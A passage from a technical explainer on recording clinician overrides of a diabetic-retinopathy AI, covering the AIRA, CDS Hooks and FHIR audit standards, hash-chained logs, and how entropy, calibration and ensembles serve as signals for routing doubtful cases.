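| 5 | 09:15:21 | The viewer shows the AI's output | AI grade, probabilities, oedema result and copies of both maps |
| 6 | 09:16:48 | She overrides the grade | Final grade "no retinopathy"; code "no lesion, or a look-alike"; tags for the off-target map and the badly registered scan |
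| 7 | 09:16:49 | The software updates the plan | Referral changes to recall in 12 months |

If the technician repeats the OCT scan, the software opens a new record, P-205, with the same photograph, the new scan and a link to P-204. If the model now gives "no retinopathy" and the clinician accepts it, the software records her acceptance under P-205 and keeps her override under P-204. If the clinic had filed both decisions under the patient's number, she would seem to have rejected and accepted the AI grade for the same eye on the same morning.

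A later outcome also needs careful labelling. If next year's photograph shows microaneurysms, they may have developed since the override. Another reader has to regrade the original photograph to find out whether she missed them. The clinic can then add that result to P-204, with the date and the reader's role.

### How AIRA records a judgement

AIRA, the trial specification that IHE published in June 2025, provides a standard way to store these judgements alongside the images. It covers only AI results in DICOM, the usual file format for medical images.

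An "AI result" is the smallest thing that someone can assess under AIRA. On a chest scan, this could be a nodule, the nodule's longest diameter or a whole file. MultiRetNet's retinopathy grade and its oedema result would be two AI results. The file that contains them is an "AI result object".

After a clinician judges the results, the software creates an "assessment status object" that records each result's status. It usually also creates a new result object containing the results she accepted, corrected or added, and sends the archive a rejection note that hides the original object. The statuses have the following codes.

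| Code | Status | Example from eye screening |
|---|---|---|
| AIRA_111 | Accepted | The clinician agrees that Eye A has no retinopathy |
| AIRA_112 | Unassessed | Nobody has judged the oedema result |
| AIRA_113 | Unable to assess | The photograph is too blurred for her to judge the grade |
| AIRA_114 | Added | She outlines a haemorrhage that the AI missed |
| AIRA_115 | Rejected | She finds that a "lesion" is a speck of dirt |
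| AIRA_116 | Modified | She changes the AI grade to the one she thinks is right |

A second code marks accepted, added and modified results as either clinically relevant or useful only for quality analysis. A third shows whether the assessment was based on one person's review, several people's review, or an automatic comparison with one person's report.

For Eye B, the clinician would accept the oedema result and modify the grade. But another clinic might mark the grade "rejected", since that status applies to any result the assessor considers incorrect. A clinic needs a written rule for replaced grades, or two graders who make the same change may record it differently.

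If the clinician chooses "modified", the status object points to the corrected grade in the new file. The AI's original grade remains only in the hidden file, so the clinic has to keep that file and let auditors open it. IHE requires that archives be able to reveal hidden objects and that display software be able to restrict them to specific users.

When a clinician accepts every result in a structured report, the software makes a copy marked "verified" and hides the original with a rejection note. A file can therefore be hidden even when the clinician agreed with the AI. Counting rejection notes would count some of these agreements as overrides, so overrides should be counted from the statuses instead.

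### Rejecting one finding or the whole file

A clinician can reject a single finding only if the file format identifies it separately. A structured report can give each result a unique identifier, and a segmentation file, which stores outlines, numbers each outline. A PDF or screenshot has no separate identifiers, so the clinician has to assess the file as a whole. If MultiRetNet delivered its grade, oedema result and heatmaps as one screenshot, a clinician couldn't use AIRA to reject only the grade.

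Even a structured report may lack these identifiers, because DICOM doesn't always require them. IHE treats a file without them as a single result, but recommends that the assessment software be able to make a new copy that includes them.

IHE rules out DICOM's "tracking" identifier for identifying a single result because it can follow the same lesion through several examinations. A patient number is unsuitable too, since it also covers several examinations. Under AIRA, a result keeps its identifier when it is copied to a new object, so an auditor also needs the object's identifier to distinguish the original from a correction.

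### What AIRA leaves to the clinic

AIRA's template has no field for a rejection reason, so the clinic has to store the reason code elsewhere and link it to the result. AIRA also has no severity levels, so changing "proliferative" to "no retinopathy" gets the same status as changing "moderate" to "severe", although only the first change cancels an urgent referral.

AIRA requires the new result object to have fields for the AI product's manufacturer, model name and software version. The software copies these values from the original object and leaves the fields empty if the values were missing there. A file can therefore comply with AIRA without showing which model version produced the grade. A clinic should make recording the version number a condition of purchase.

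AIRA also doesn't define how to assess a result, including whether the clinician should read the image before seeing the AI's output and how to make sure her judgement is correct. IHE warns that the assessments are of limited use for retraining models unless a clinic adds its own processes. AIRA has no rule for when two people assess the same result at the same time and disagree, so an eye clinic would need its own rule for arbitration.

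### Testing and adoption

The idea for AIRA came partly from a four-day test in Trieste in 2024, in which 15 people from nine organisations connected eight systems for reporting chest and head scans with AI (Kammerer, 2025). They found they needed a standard way to pass on assessments of AI findings. Kämmerer, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) proposed one that July in *AI Result Approval for Imaging (AIRAI)*. IHE Europe listed a draft as open for public comment until late March 2025.

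AIRA was a topic at the 2025 follow-up to the Trieste test, and *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) includes it in a proposed workflow for reporting with AI. No vendor or hospital seems to have published AIRA test results by October 2026, so there is little sign that clinics use it.

Progress could be slow, judging by a related specification, IHE's *AI Results*, which standardises how systems store, retrieve and display AI output. Thirteen vendors tested it between 2022 and 2025, according to IHE, but it missed its planned move to final status in 2025, and one part remained untested.

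Vendors test such specifications at week-long events called Connectathons, where IHE has neutral monitors evaluate the results. A pass shows that products can exchange the files, but a clinic would still have to test whether its own clinicians use the statuses consistently.

### Sending an override to the AI service

AIRA keeps the judgement in the image archive, which the company running the AI may not be able to see. HL7's *CDS Hooks* lets a clinic's record system send the company a message about the judgement. HL7 develops standards for exchanging health data, and CDS stands for clinical decision support.

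A "hook" is a point in the clinician's work, such as opening a patient's record, at which the record system requests advice from an outside service. The service returns one or more "cards", short messages that can include suggestions and a list of override reasons. HL7 expects a response within about half a second, so an eye clinic would probably run the model beforehand and have the service look up the result.

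When the clinician acts on a card, the record system can send feedback. For Eye B, the message could look like this:

```json
{
  "feedback": [
    {
      "card": "b7c1e0d4-52a9-4f0e-9a3b-6d1f8e2c7a10",
      "outcome": "overridden",
      "overrideReason": {
        "reason": {
          "code": "no-lesion-or-look-alike",
          "system": "urn:example:eye-override-reasons"
        },
        "userComment": "Photograph sharp, no lesion. OCT badly registered."
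      },
      "outcomeTimestamp": "2026-10-05T09:16:48Z"
    }
  ]
}
```

"Card" is the card's unique identifier. It differs from the prediction identifier because a service might send separate cards for the grade and the oedema result. The service therefore has to store the link between the card and P-204. "Outcome" can only be "accepted" or "overridden". "System" names the list that the reason code comes from. HL7 has no standard list of override reasons, and a record system may add its own reasons to those the service offers, so the same code could mean different things in two clinics.

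The override reason is optional. If the clinician picks one from the card, the message must include its code, and she may also be able to add a comment. A draft of the next version, HL7's *Definitions for the CDSHooksFeedback logical model*, explicitly requires an override reason to contain a code, a comment or both.

The message has no standard field for the clinician's role or her replacement grade. The company would learn that someone rejected "non-proliferative", but not whether she chose "no retinopathy" or "proliferative". HL7 allows extra fields by agreement, and the replacement grade should be one of them.

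Agreement can also go unrecorded. In *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion*, an online discussion among CDS Hooks contributors started by Raj M (2020), one contributor explained that clinicians can override a card but can accept only the suggestions on it. If a card merely stated "no retinopathy", a clinician could override it but not formally accept it. Adding a suggestion such as "record this grade" would let the clinician record agreement by accepting the suggestion.

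If the clinician ignores a card, the record system sends nothing, partly because she may still act on it later. The service can't distinguish a card she read and ignored from one she never saw. It also receives no feedback on a card without an identifier. A log built from these messages alone would be incomplete, so the clinic should record every display itself.

### AuditEvent and Provenance

Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), another HL7 standard, divides health records into units called resources. Two of them help reconstruct an override. AuditEvent records who did what on a system, when and from where. It can include failed attempts and cases where someone opened a record without changing it. Provenance describes where a piece of data came from, including the people, software and earlier data involved.

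| Question about Eye B | AuditEvent | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Who opened the photograph at 09:14? | Yes | No |
| Did anyone without permission try to open it? | Yes | No |
| Which images and model version produced the AI grade? | Not usually | Yes |
| Which AI grade did the clinician's grade replace? | Not usually | Yes |

For Eye B, one Provenance resource would link the AI grade to the model version and the two images. Another would link the final grade to the clinician and to the AI grade she revised. The second resource can also carry a digital signature, which shows whether anyone has changed the signed data. AuditEvents would record when she opened the images and saved her grade.

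A clinic needs Provenance to explain how one grade led to another, and a list of actions to show who only viewed a result. Neither resource replaces the stored probabilities and maps.

IHE strongly recommends that systems using AIRA also keep an audit trail of when and where software distributes and displays AI results. In that trail, a rejection note appears as an "instances deleted" event, even though the archive may have only hidden the file. An auditor who sees this event should check the archive before concluding that the AI's original grade is gone.

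### Making alterations visible

An audit record is weak evidence if someone can change it without leaving a trace after a patient complains. The basic protection is append-only storage, which lets the software add entries but not edit or delete them. If a clinician realises that she chose the wrong reason code, she adds a new entry that refers to the original, gives the right code and shows when she made the correction.

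An administrator may still be able to get around the software and edit the storage directly. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable. The software computes a hash for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's hash:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the text of entry $n$, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous hash, $\|$ means joining the two, and $H$ is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. If someone changes the first grade in entry 4 to "non-proliferative", the entry no longer matches its stored hash. If they replace that hash too, entry 5 no longer matches its own, and so on to the end of the log.

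Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recompute every later hash. They could also delete the last few entries, because a shortened chain is still consistent. The clinic can detect both kinds of tampering by regularly sending the latest hash to an organisation that its administrators don't control. If it does so every midnight, an administrator could still rewrite Monday's entries undetected on Monday afternoon, but if they did so on Tuesday, the new hashes wouldn't match the outside copy.

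The images should stay outside the chain, with only their hashes in the log. The clinic can then delete an image without breaking the chain when the legal retention period ends. A hash can't restore a damaged image, so the clinic also needs backups.

Clock errors can make an audit record misleading by reversing the order of events. In Eye B's record, the clinician locked her grade one second before the AI grade appeared. Suppose the viewer records the lock and a separate server records the release of the AI grade. If the viewer's clock is five seconds fast, the log will show the lock at 09:15:25 and the AI grade at 09:15:21, as if she had seen the AI grade before locking her own.

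AIRA requires assessment software to synchronise its clock with a time server, and CDS Hooks uses Coordinated Universal Time, which avoids an ambiguous hour when clocks go back in autumn. The first grade is important enough that it would be safer not to rely on clocks. The server can withhold the AI grade until it has received the locked first grade, and number the two events in order.

Each grader needs a personal account, because with a shared login the clinic can't tell who overrode a grade. Graders should be able to add entries to the audit record, but no one should be able to both enter grades and manage the storage. The clinic should also log who reads the record, since it contains patients' medical details.

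CDS Hooks encrypts the connection between organisations, and where a service requires authentication, the record system sends a signed token with each request to prove its identity. The signature covers only the token, so it can't show whether someone altered the feedback message after it arrived. The company should therefore add incoming messages to its own hash chain.

### What a click doesn't show

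These protections preserve what the software recorded, which may not accurately reflect what the clinician did. Eye B's log shows that the images were on the screen for 75 seconds before someone using the clinician's account locked a grade. She may have searched the photograph carefully or answered the phone. A long display time is therefore only weak evidence that somebody read the image properly, although a very short one is good evidence that nobody did.

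Recording graders' eye movements wouldn't show whether they are really checking the images, since readers' eye movements hardly changed in the July 2026 mammography study even as detection fell. A clinic could test this by inserting a few past cases with known disease and a wrong AI grade, and counting how many the graders catch.

Acceptances are especially hard to interpret because a log of the non-referrals that GPs in Navarre accepted would look the same whether or not they had studied the photographs.

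A clinician may accept an AI result without clicking anything. Kämmerer and colleagues give the example of an AI that finds no collapsed lung and a radiologist's report that doesn't mention one. The radiologist may have looked and agreed, or may have missed a collapsed lung. They ask whether this omission is enough to validate the AI's result, and for an audit it shouldn't be.

AIRA has a code for assessments based on an automatic comparison with a report, which lets an auditor distinguish them from assessments based on a person's direct review. Each status object can have only one basis, so the clinic has to store the two kinds of assessment in separate objects. When AIRA is used to monitor performance, any finding that nobody marks as incorrect also counts as accepted. A clinic should label these findings as accepted by default.

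### Why the clinic should save the map

If a clinic saves storage by regenerating saliency maps on request, the new map may not match the one the clinician saw. The developer may have updated the model or changed how the software resizes images, or someone may ask for the map of a different class. A different colour scale can make the same values look more or less alarming. Even an unchanged model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware.

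If a regenerated map for Eye B highlighted a normal part of the OCT scan, the clinician's off-target tag would look like a mistake. Saving the original map takes little storage, because MultiRetNet's Grad-CAM grid has only 49 values for each image and the coloured picture is a small file. The clinic should keep both, because a developer can analyse the values and the picture shows what was on the screen.

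For an audit, the saved map is evidence of what the clinician saw, not of why the model chose its grade.

### Reconstructing the decision a year later

Suppose Eye B's patient returns after a year with proliferative retinopathy, and the clinic wants to know whether the override was reasonable. An auditor should start by checking the hash chain against the outside copy and the images against their hashes. She can then read the stored probabilities and look at the maps, with the images arranged as they were on the clinician's screen.

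Next, she can run the archived model version on the original images. If the probabilities match, she has good evidence that the log recorded the model's output correctly. If they don't, the stored values are still the best record of what the clinician saw, and the developer has to explain the difference. This test is possible only if someone has kept the old model and the software that prepared its images, so the clinic should require this in its contract with the developer.

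To judge the override, the auditor needs a new reading of the original photograph. A reader who knows that the patient developed serious disease may find a microaneurysm that she would otherwise have dismissed as a speck. The auditor should mix the photograph with others from the same month, leave out the AI grades and outcomes, and ask several readers to grade them all. If most readers also see no retinopathy in the original photograph, the clinician's grade was reasonable on the evidence she had, even if the AI was right.

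## Predictive entropy as a signal of doubt

According to Eye B's log, the clinic's software computed an entropy of 0.22 and put the case in the ordinary queue before any clinician had looked at it. Islam and colleagues want to use predictive entropy to choose which eyes go to a more senior reader. This makes sense only if wrong grades tend to have higher entropy than right ones.

### Calculating entropy

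The software multiplies each probability by its natural logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of grade $k$. The entropy is zero if one grade has a probability of 1, and it is highest when all grades are equally probable. For three grades, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.099.

| | Part from "no retinopathy" | Part from "non-proliferative" | Part from "proliferative" | Entropy |
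|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye A | 0.049 | 0.129 | 0.046 | 0.224 |
| Eye B | 0.129 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.224 |
| Eye C | 0.352 | 0.364 | 0.230 | 0.947 |

(Eye C's parts add up to 0.946 because of rounding.)

Raising *e* to the power of the entropy makes these values easier to interpret. Eye C's entropy of 0.947 becomes 2.6, which means the model's probability is as spread out as if 2.6 grades were equally likely. For Eyes A and B, the result is 1.25.

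Entropy therefore flags Eye C, but no threshold can separate Eye A from Eye B, even if the model was wrong about Eye B.

Entropy also doesn't depend on what the grades mean. Suppose a model gives an eye probabilities of 0.90 for "no retinopathy", 0.02 for "non-proliferative" and 0.08 for "proliferative". The entropy is 0.375, and it would be the same if the last two probabilities were swapped, even though an 8% chance of proliferative disease is much more worrying than a 2% chance.

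Entropy can also be high when the model has little doubt about disease. An eye with probabilities of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49 has an entropy of 0.777, although the model gives a 98% chance of disease and the main doubt is how urgently to refer. A clinic that cares mainly about whether to refer could add the two disease probabilities together before calculating entropy. This eye's entropy would then fall to 0.098, while Eye C's would be 0.692, almost the maximum of 0.693 for two options.

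### MultiRetNet's 15 errors

Islam and colleagues calculated the entropy of the retinopathy grade for each of their 85 test eyes. Entropy averaged 0.456 for the 70 correct grades and 0.686 for the 15 wrong ones. They compared the two groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every wrong grade with every correct one and counts how often each has the higher entropy.

There are 15 × 70 = 1,050 pairs of one wrong and one right grade. The right grade had the higher entropy in 255 of them (the test statistic, U), or 24%, so the wrong grade had the higher entropy in about 76%. An uninformative score would give about 50%. The one-sided p-value was 0.00095, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

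The two groups still overlap a lot. Any eye whose highest probability is below 0.5 has an entropy above 0.693, so the four healthy test eyes that apparently resembled Eye C had a higher entropy than the average for wrong grades, although the model graded them correctly.

The result also gives little information about the errors that matter most, which are diseased eyes that the model graded as healthy. Only three of the 15 errors were of this kind, and Islam and colleagues do not report their entropies separately. Nine of the others were healthy eyes graded as diseased, and three were non-proliferative eyes graded as proliferative. All three missed cases of disease could have had lower entropy than every correct grade. To produce the same result, the other 12 errors would then need to have had higher entropy than the correct grade in 795 of their 840 pairings with correct grades (95%), which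 is possible.

The 76% is imprecise because there were so few errors. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 61% to 91%, and it treats the eyes as independent, although many were pairs from the same patient. A threshold's performance would be even less certain. If a clinic chose one that flagged 12 of the 15 errors, it could plausibly flag anywhere from 52% to 96% of new errors. All the eyes also came from one hospital, with one set of equipment and mostly South Asian patients.

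### Calibration

Entropy is calculated from the model's probabilities, so it is misleading if those probabilities are inaccurate. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often its grades are correct. For example, when it grades eyes with a probability of 80%, about 80% of those grades should be correct. Many models are overconfident, so their entropies are too low.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the images into bins by the model's confidence, meaning the probability of its chosen grade, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

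$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_m-\mathrm{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of images in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose one bin holds 100 eye images with an average confidence of 95%, and the model got 80 right. Another holds 100 with an average confidence of 60%, and the model got 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, and the bins are equal in size, so the calibration error is 0.10.

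Islam and colleagues tested calibration for macular oedema but not for the retinopathy grades, which the entropy comes from. As a rough check, their published averages give an average confidence of 81.1% across all 85 eyes, and the model got 82.4% right. This is reassuring, but overconfidence on some eyes could cancel out underconfidence on others.

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. Before a network produces probabilities, it computes a raw score $z_k$ for each grade. The developer divides every score by the same number, the temperature $T$:

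$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The developer chooses the value that best fits a set of graded images that the model did not train on. The AI grade stays the same, because the highest score is still the highest, but the entropy can change a great deal. This is what a temperature of 2 does to the example eyes:

| | New probabilities | Entropy before | Entropy after |
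|---|---|---|---|
| Eye A | 0.76, 0.16, 0.08 | 0.224 | 0.695 |
| Eye B | 0.16, 0.76, 0.08 | 0.224 | 0.695 |
| Eye C | 0.42, 0.39, 0.19 | 0.947 | 1.048 |

The clinic in Eye B's log used an entropy threshold of 0.60. Before recalibration, only Eye C's entropy was above the threshold. Afterwards, all three eyes were above it, so a clinic that recalibrates its model has to set the threshold again.

With three grades, temperature scaling can change which of two eyes has the higher entropy. An eye with probabilities of 0.916, 0.042 and 0.042 has an entropy of 0.35, compared with 0.69 for an eye whose probability is split evenly between two grades. At a temperature of 2, the first eye's entropy rises to 0.82 while the second's stays at 0.69.

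In *CalibCause*, Sulman, Jamil and colleagues (2026) measured how much such corrections help on 10,263 retinal photographs with five severity grades. Their five models had calibration errors of 0.173 to 0.270 before correction and 0.055 to 0.149 after temperature scaling. Vector scaling, which gives each grade its own multiplier and offset, reduced the errors to between 0.025 and 0.036, but unlike temperature scaling, it can change the AI grade.

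A model can be well calibrated and still produce entropies that do not help a clinic choose which eyes to review. About 68% of the Dhaka eyes had no retinopathy, 20% had non-proliferative disease and 12% had proliferative disease. A model that gave every eye those three probabilities would be well calibrated at that hospital, but every eye would have the same entropy.

### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

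A model's prediction can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous, for example when a red dot could be a microaneurysm or a speck of dirt. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it. A prediction can also be uncertain because the training data contained few similar images, which can happen when the patient has a rare condition or the clinic has bought a new camera. This is epistemic uncertainty, and training on more such images should reduce it.

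A single set of probabilities can't separate the two, but an ensemble can give some indication. An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately for the same task. If the image is ambiguous, each model should spread its probability over several grades. If the image is unfamiliar, each may be confident, but in different grades, because nothing in their training settled the answer. The total entropy splits accordingly:

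$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H(p_n)+I$$

$\bar p$ is the average of the $N$ models' probabilities, and $H(\bar p)$ is its entropy. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average of the models' own entropies. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information, which measures how much the models disagree.

Suppose a clinic runs two models on the same eye.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
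|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.42, 0.10 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.10 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.95, 0.01 | 0.742 | 0.224 | 0.519 |

In the first row, both models give the probabilities of Eye C and all the uncertainty appears to come from the image. In the second, one model gives the probabilities of Eye A and the other those of Eye B. Each looks confident alone, and only the comparison shows that something is wrong. (The last row is off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

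MultiRetNet's entropy comes from one model, so it can't show disagreement between models. But Islam and colleagues trained five more versions for cross-validation, and running all five on new patients would be an easy way to test whether mutual information catches errors that entropy misses.

An ensemble works only if its members can disagree. Models trained on the same photographs may share a blind spot. If they do, they will all be confidently wrong, and the mutual information will be close to zero.

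Another way to test an uncertainty score is to compare it with clinicians' doubts. In *Expert-validated estimation of diagnostic uncertainty for deep neural networks*, Ayhan, Kühlewein and colleagues used experts to validate uncertainty estimates for retinopathy. A clinic could ask five ophthalmologists whether to refer each eye, and check whether the model's entropy is higher when they split three to two than when they all agree. If it is, the entropy probably reflects real ambiguity in the images. But a perfect match would not be ideal, because entropy should also be high for eyes that are easy for people to judge but unlike anything in the model's training data.

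### Other ways to score doubt

*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compared several uncertainty scores on more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets. The photographs covered diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, and the models classified each one only by whether it showed disease that needed referral.

| Score | How the software gets it | Extra work in the comparison |
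|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | Subtracts the probability of the AI grade from 1 | None |
| Predictive entropy | Uses all the probabilities from one run | None |
| Dropout sampling | Runs the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary | 50 runs |
| Test-time augmentation | Grades altered copies of the photograph and measures how much the answers vary | 20 copies |
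| Ensemble | Compares separately trained models | 5 trained final layers |
| Conformal prediction | Lists every grade that remains plausible | A held-out set of graded images |

With only two possible answers, entropy and the highest probability always rank images by uncertainty in the same order, because the probability of one answer determines the probability of the other. Mardhani (2026) got identical results from the two scores for this reason in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*.

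With three grades, two cases can have the same highest probability but different entropy. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 give an entropy of 0.673, while 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 give 0.950. Islam and colleagues report that the highest probability averaged 0.835 for correct grades and 0.698 for wrong ones, but they ran the ranking test only on entropy. The highest probability is a simpler score and might have done just as well on that test.

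Jebeli and colleagues found no score that was best for every disease and model, and scores that required more computation did not consistently beat the simple ones. For example, test-time augmentation reduced one general-purpose model's calibration error for glaucoma from 0.171 to 0.059 but increased it for diabetic retinopathy from 0.045 to 0.063. It also made a model pretrained on retinal photographs worse at detecting macular degeneration, reducing its area under the curve from 0.883 to 0.810.

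Dropout sampling and ensembles barely changed the general-purpose model's calibration error for retinopathy (0.044 for both). But this was a weak test of ensembles, because Jebeli and colleagues trained only a small final layer on top of a fixed network, so the five members shared nearly all their computation. If the fixed network discards a faint lesion, none of the five can detect it, so the lesion can't make their predictions differ. Five fully separate networks might do better, but they would require much more computation.

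Conformal prediction gives the clinician a set of grades instead of a number. In a common version, the developer records the probability the model gave to the correct grade for each held-out image. If that probability was at least 0.30 for 90% of the images, the software lists every grade with a probability of at least 0.30 for each new eye. Eye A gets "no retinopathy", Eye B gets "non-proliferative", and Eye C gets both, so the clinician knows which grades to choose between.

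If the new patients resemble those in the held-out set, about 90% of the lists will contain the right grade. Jebeli and colleagues found that the method came close to its target across diseases and models. But the 90% is an average over all patients, so in a clinic where 90 of every 100 eyes are healthy, the software could meet the target by including the right grade for every healthy eye and for none of the diseased ones. A developer can avoid this by setting a separate cut-off for each grade, if the held-out set contains enough diseased eyes.

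Conformal prediction doesn't warn the clinician about Eye B either, because it lists only one grade for that eye, as it does for Eye A.

### How many errors the scores catch

Researchers have tested uncertainty-based referral on retinal photographs since at least 2017. They usually rank the images by uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain ones and measure how well the model does on the rest. Ramalingam (2025) found the expected trade-off, with predictions becoming more reliable as the model made fewer of them.

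Accuracy on the remaining images can be misleading, because it doesn't show how many errors are left or how many correct grades the clinic set aside. When Sulman and colleagues set aside the least confident 20% of images, the accuracy of the best model they tested rose from 86.5% to 92.3%. These figures imply that roughly 750 of the about 2,050 images set aside had wrong grades. Setting those 2,050 images aside therefore removed just over half of the model's errors, but almost two-thirds of them had the right grade.

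Mardhani counted missed disease directly. The study used RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal images, to turn each photograph into 1,024 numbers, and trained small final layers to detect moderate or worse retinopathy. One of them missed three of 154 diseased cases in an Indian dataset called APTOS. Setting aside the 20% of images with the highest entropy removed all three misses. This is limited evidence, because there were only three misses to find and Mardhani had picked that version of the model for its high sensitivity.

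DDR, a larger Chinese dataset, was harder. A model trained on it missed 129 cases, and 72 of these remained after Mardhani set aside the 20% of predictions with the highest entropy. Mutual information did slightly worse, leaving 83.

The table compares these results with setting aside the same number of images at random, which would remove about 20% of the errors on average.

| Model | Errors at first | Left after using the score | Expected after random selection |
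|---|---|---|---|
| Sulman and colleagues, wrong grades | about 1,390 | about 630 | about 1,110 |
| Mardhani, trained and tested on APTOS, missed cases | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Mardhani, trained and tested on DDR, missed cases | 129 | 72 | 103 |
| Mardhani, trained on APTOS and tested on DDR, missed cases | 616 | 519 | 493 |

In the last row, choosing images by entropy was slightly worse than choosing them at random.

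### New cameras, populations and graders

The failure in the last row came from moving a model between datasets. The model missed three cases in APTOS but 616 of 844 in DDR, and most of the missed DDR cases had fairly low entropy. Its final layer used a method intended to make a model less certain about inputs far from its training data, but the method didn't work in this test.

Temperature scaling could not have fixed this, because with two possible answers it changes the entropy values but not their order, so the same images would still be in the top 20%. One failed transfer doesn't show that entropy always fails on new data, and this model performed so poorly on DDR that any accuracy check would have revealed the problem. But a clinic that skipped this check and relied on entropy to flag unfamiliar images would have missed hundreds of patients who needed referral.

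Calibration can also worsen on outside data. Sulman and colleagues found that one of their models had a calibration error of 0.031 on its own test images after vector scaling, and errors of 0.130 and 0.195 on two outside datasets. The comparison is approximate because they do not say whether they rescaled the outside results. The model's accuracy fell from 82.9% on its own test images to 62.4% and 68.8% on the outside datasets.

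The entropy can be inaccurate in a new population even if diseased eyes look the same everywhere. Suppose the model correctly gives Eye C a 52% chance of disease at a clinic where a third of eyes have retinopathy. At a clinic where only a tenth do, the same pair of images would indicate a chance of about 19%. The two-way entropy should fall from 0.69 to 0.49, but the model will still give 0.69 unless someone adjusts it for the new clinic.

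Graders also differ between places. Sulman and colleagues trained a model without any images from EyePACS, a large American screening dataset, and tested it there. Its agreement with the human grades, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.533. Adjusting only the model's cut-offs between grades, using 200 labelled EyePACS images, raised this to 0.621. Part of the disagreement therefore arose because EyePACS graders set the boundaries between grades differently from the graders of the training images.

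Entropy is unlikely to reveal errors caused by differences in grading standards. A photograph may be sharp and similar to the training images, and every model in an ensemble may grade it "mild" because the graders who labelled the training data would have done the same. If local graders call the same eye moderate, the AI grade is wrong at that clinic and the patient misses a referral. The only way to detect such errors is to compare the model's grades with local ones, and a few hundred labelled images would be a reasonable start.

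### Poor photographs

A blurred photograph may produce either high or low entropy. *DRetNet* uses dropout sampling to map where the model is uncertain, and its examples show large uncertain areas in poor photographs and very small ones in good photographs, though a few examples can't show how often this happens. Blur can also hide small lesions and leave a smooth image that resembles a healthy retina, so the model may predict "no retinopathy" with low entropy.

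Poor photographs often come from sicker patients. Sulman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the share of eyes that needed referral rose as image quality fell, from 17.4% to 27.8% in one dataset and from 28.6% to 81.9% in another, DDR. A model that is confidently wrong about blurred images would therefore miss disease where it is most common.

A separate quality check before grading, like the one Moya-Sánchez and colleagues built, is safer than relying on entropy to catch bad photographs. A clinic can also test its own model by starting with sharp photographs of eyes with known retinopathy, blurring copies in small steps and running the model on each copy. If the grade changes to "no retinopathy" while the entropy is still low, the clinic can't use entropy to decide which photographs to retake.

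## Routing doubtful cases to a senior reader or a second opinion

A clinic with a useful uncertainty score still has to decide who reads the doubtful cases, how many that person can take and how long a patient may wait. Islam and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a more senior reader or getting a second opinion, but they do not suggest a routing threshold (the uncertainty score above which a case gets this extra review).

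### A routing rule in seven steps

The rule below is one way to fill the gap. Its time limits are invented, and its threshold of 0.60 comes from Eye B's log.

1. Check the quality of both images and retake any that are too poor to use. If the photograph is still unreadable, refer the patient and stop.
2. Run the model and compute the entropy of the retinopathy grade.
3. Compare the entropy with the routing threshold of 0.60.
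4. Assign a reader. Cases above the threshold go to a named senior reader, and the rest go to the ordinary queue.
5. Set a time limit of one working day if the model gives proliferative disease a probability of 0.10 or more, and five working days otherwise. If the limit passes, send the case to a named deputy. If the deputy misses the limit too, refer the patient.
6. Compare the reader's grade with the AI grade. If the two lead to different referrals, ask a further reader to arbitrate.
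7. Release the referral or the recall, and add the decision to the audit record.

Eye C has an entropy of 0.947 and a 0.10 probability of proliferative disease, so a senior reader would have one working day to grade it. Eye B's entropy of 0.22 would put it in the ordinary queue, but a quality check that covered the OCT scan would already have prompted a repeat.

A case that nobody reads in time should be referred, because an unnecessary appointment does less harm than a year's delay in treating proliferative disease. Holding back every referral until the senior reader has read the case, as Islam and colleagues suggest, can also delay patients who clearly need one. If a model gives an eye probabilities of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, the clinic can book the ophthalmologist appointment at once and let the senior reader decide how urgent it is.

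### Uncertainty and disease risk

A clinic can also route cases by disease risk, which will select different eyes. In the table, risk is the probability of proliferative disease, and any eye above 20% goes to the senior reader. Eyes D, E and F are invented.

| | Probabilities | Risk | Entropy | Routed on risk? | Routed on uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye A | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 1% | 0.22 | No | No |
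| Eye D | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 1% | 0.74 | No | Yes |
| Eye E | 0.01, 0.04, 0.95 | 95% | 0.22 | Yes | No |
| Eye F | 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | 49% | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |

Routing on uncertainty is meant to catch wrong grades, and routing on risk to catch sick patients. A senior reader could easily change Eye D's grade but would probably just confirm Eye E's, which may still be worthwhile if the next step is urgent treatment. If Eye A has disease that the model confidently missed, neither rule will send it for review.

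### Choosing the threshold

An error–coverage curve shows, for each possible threshold, the share of cases that stay on the ordinary path (the coverage) and the error rate among them. To draw it, a clinic takes local images with known grades, sets aside more and more of the most uncertain ones, and recalculates the error rate among the rest each time.

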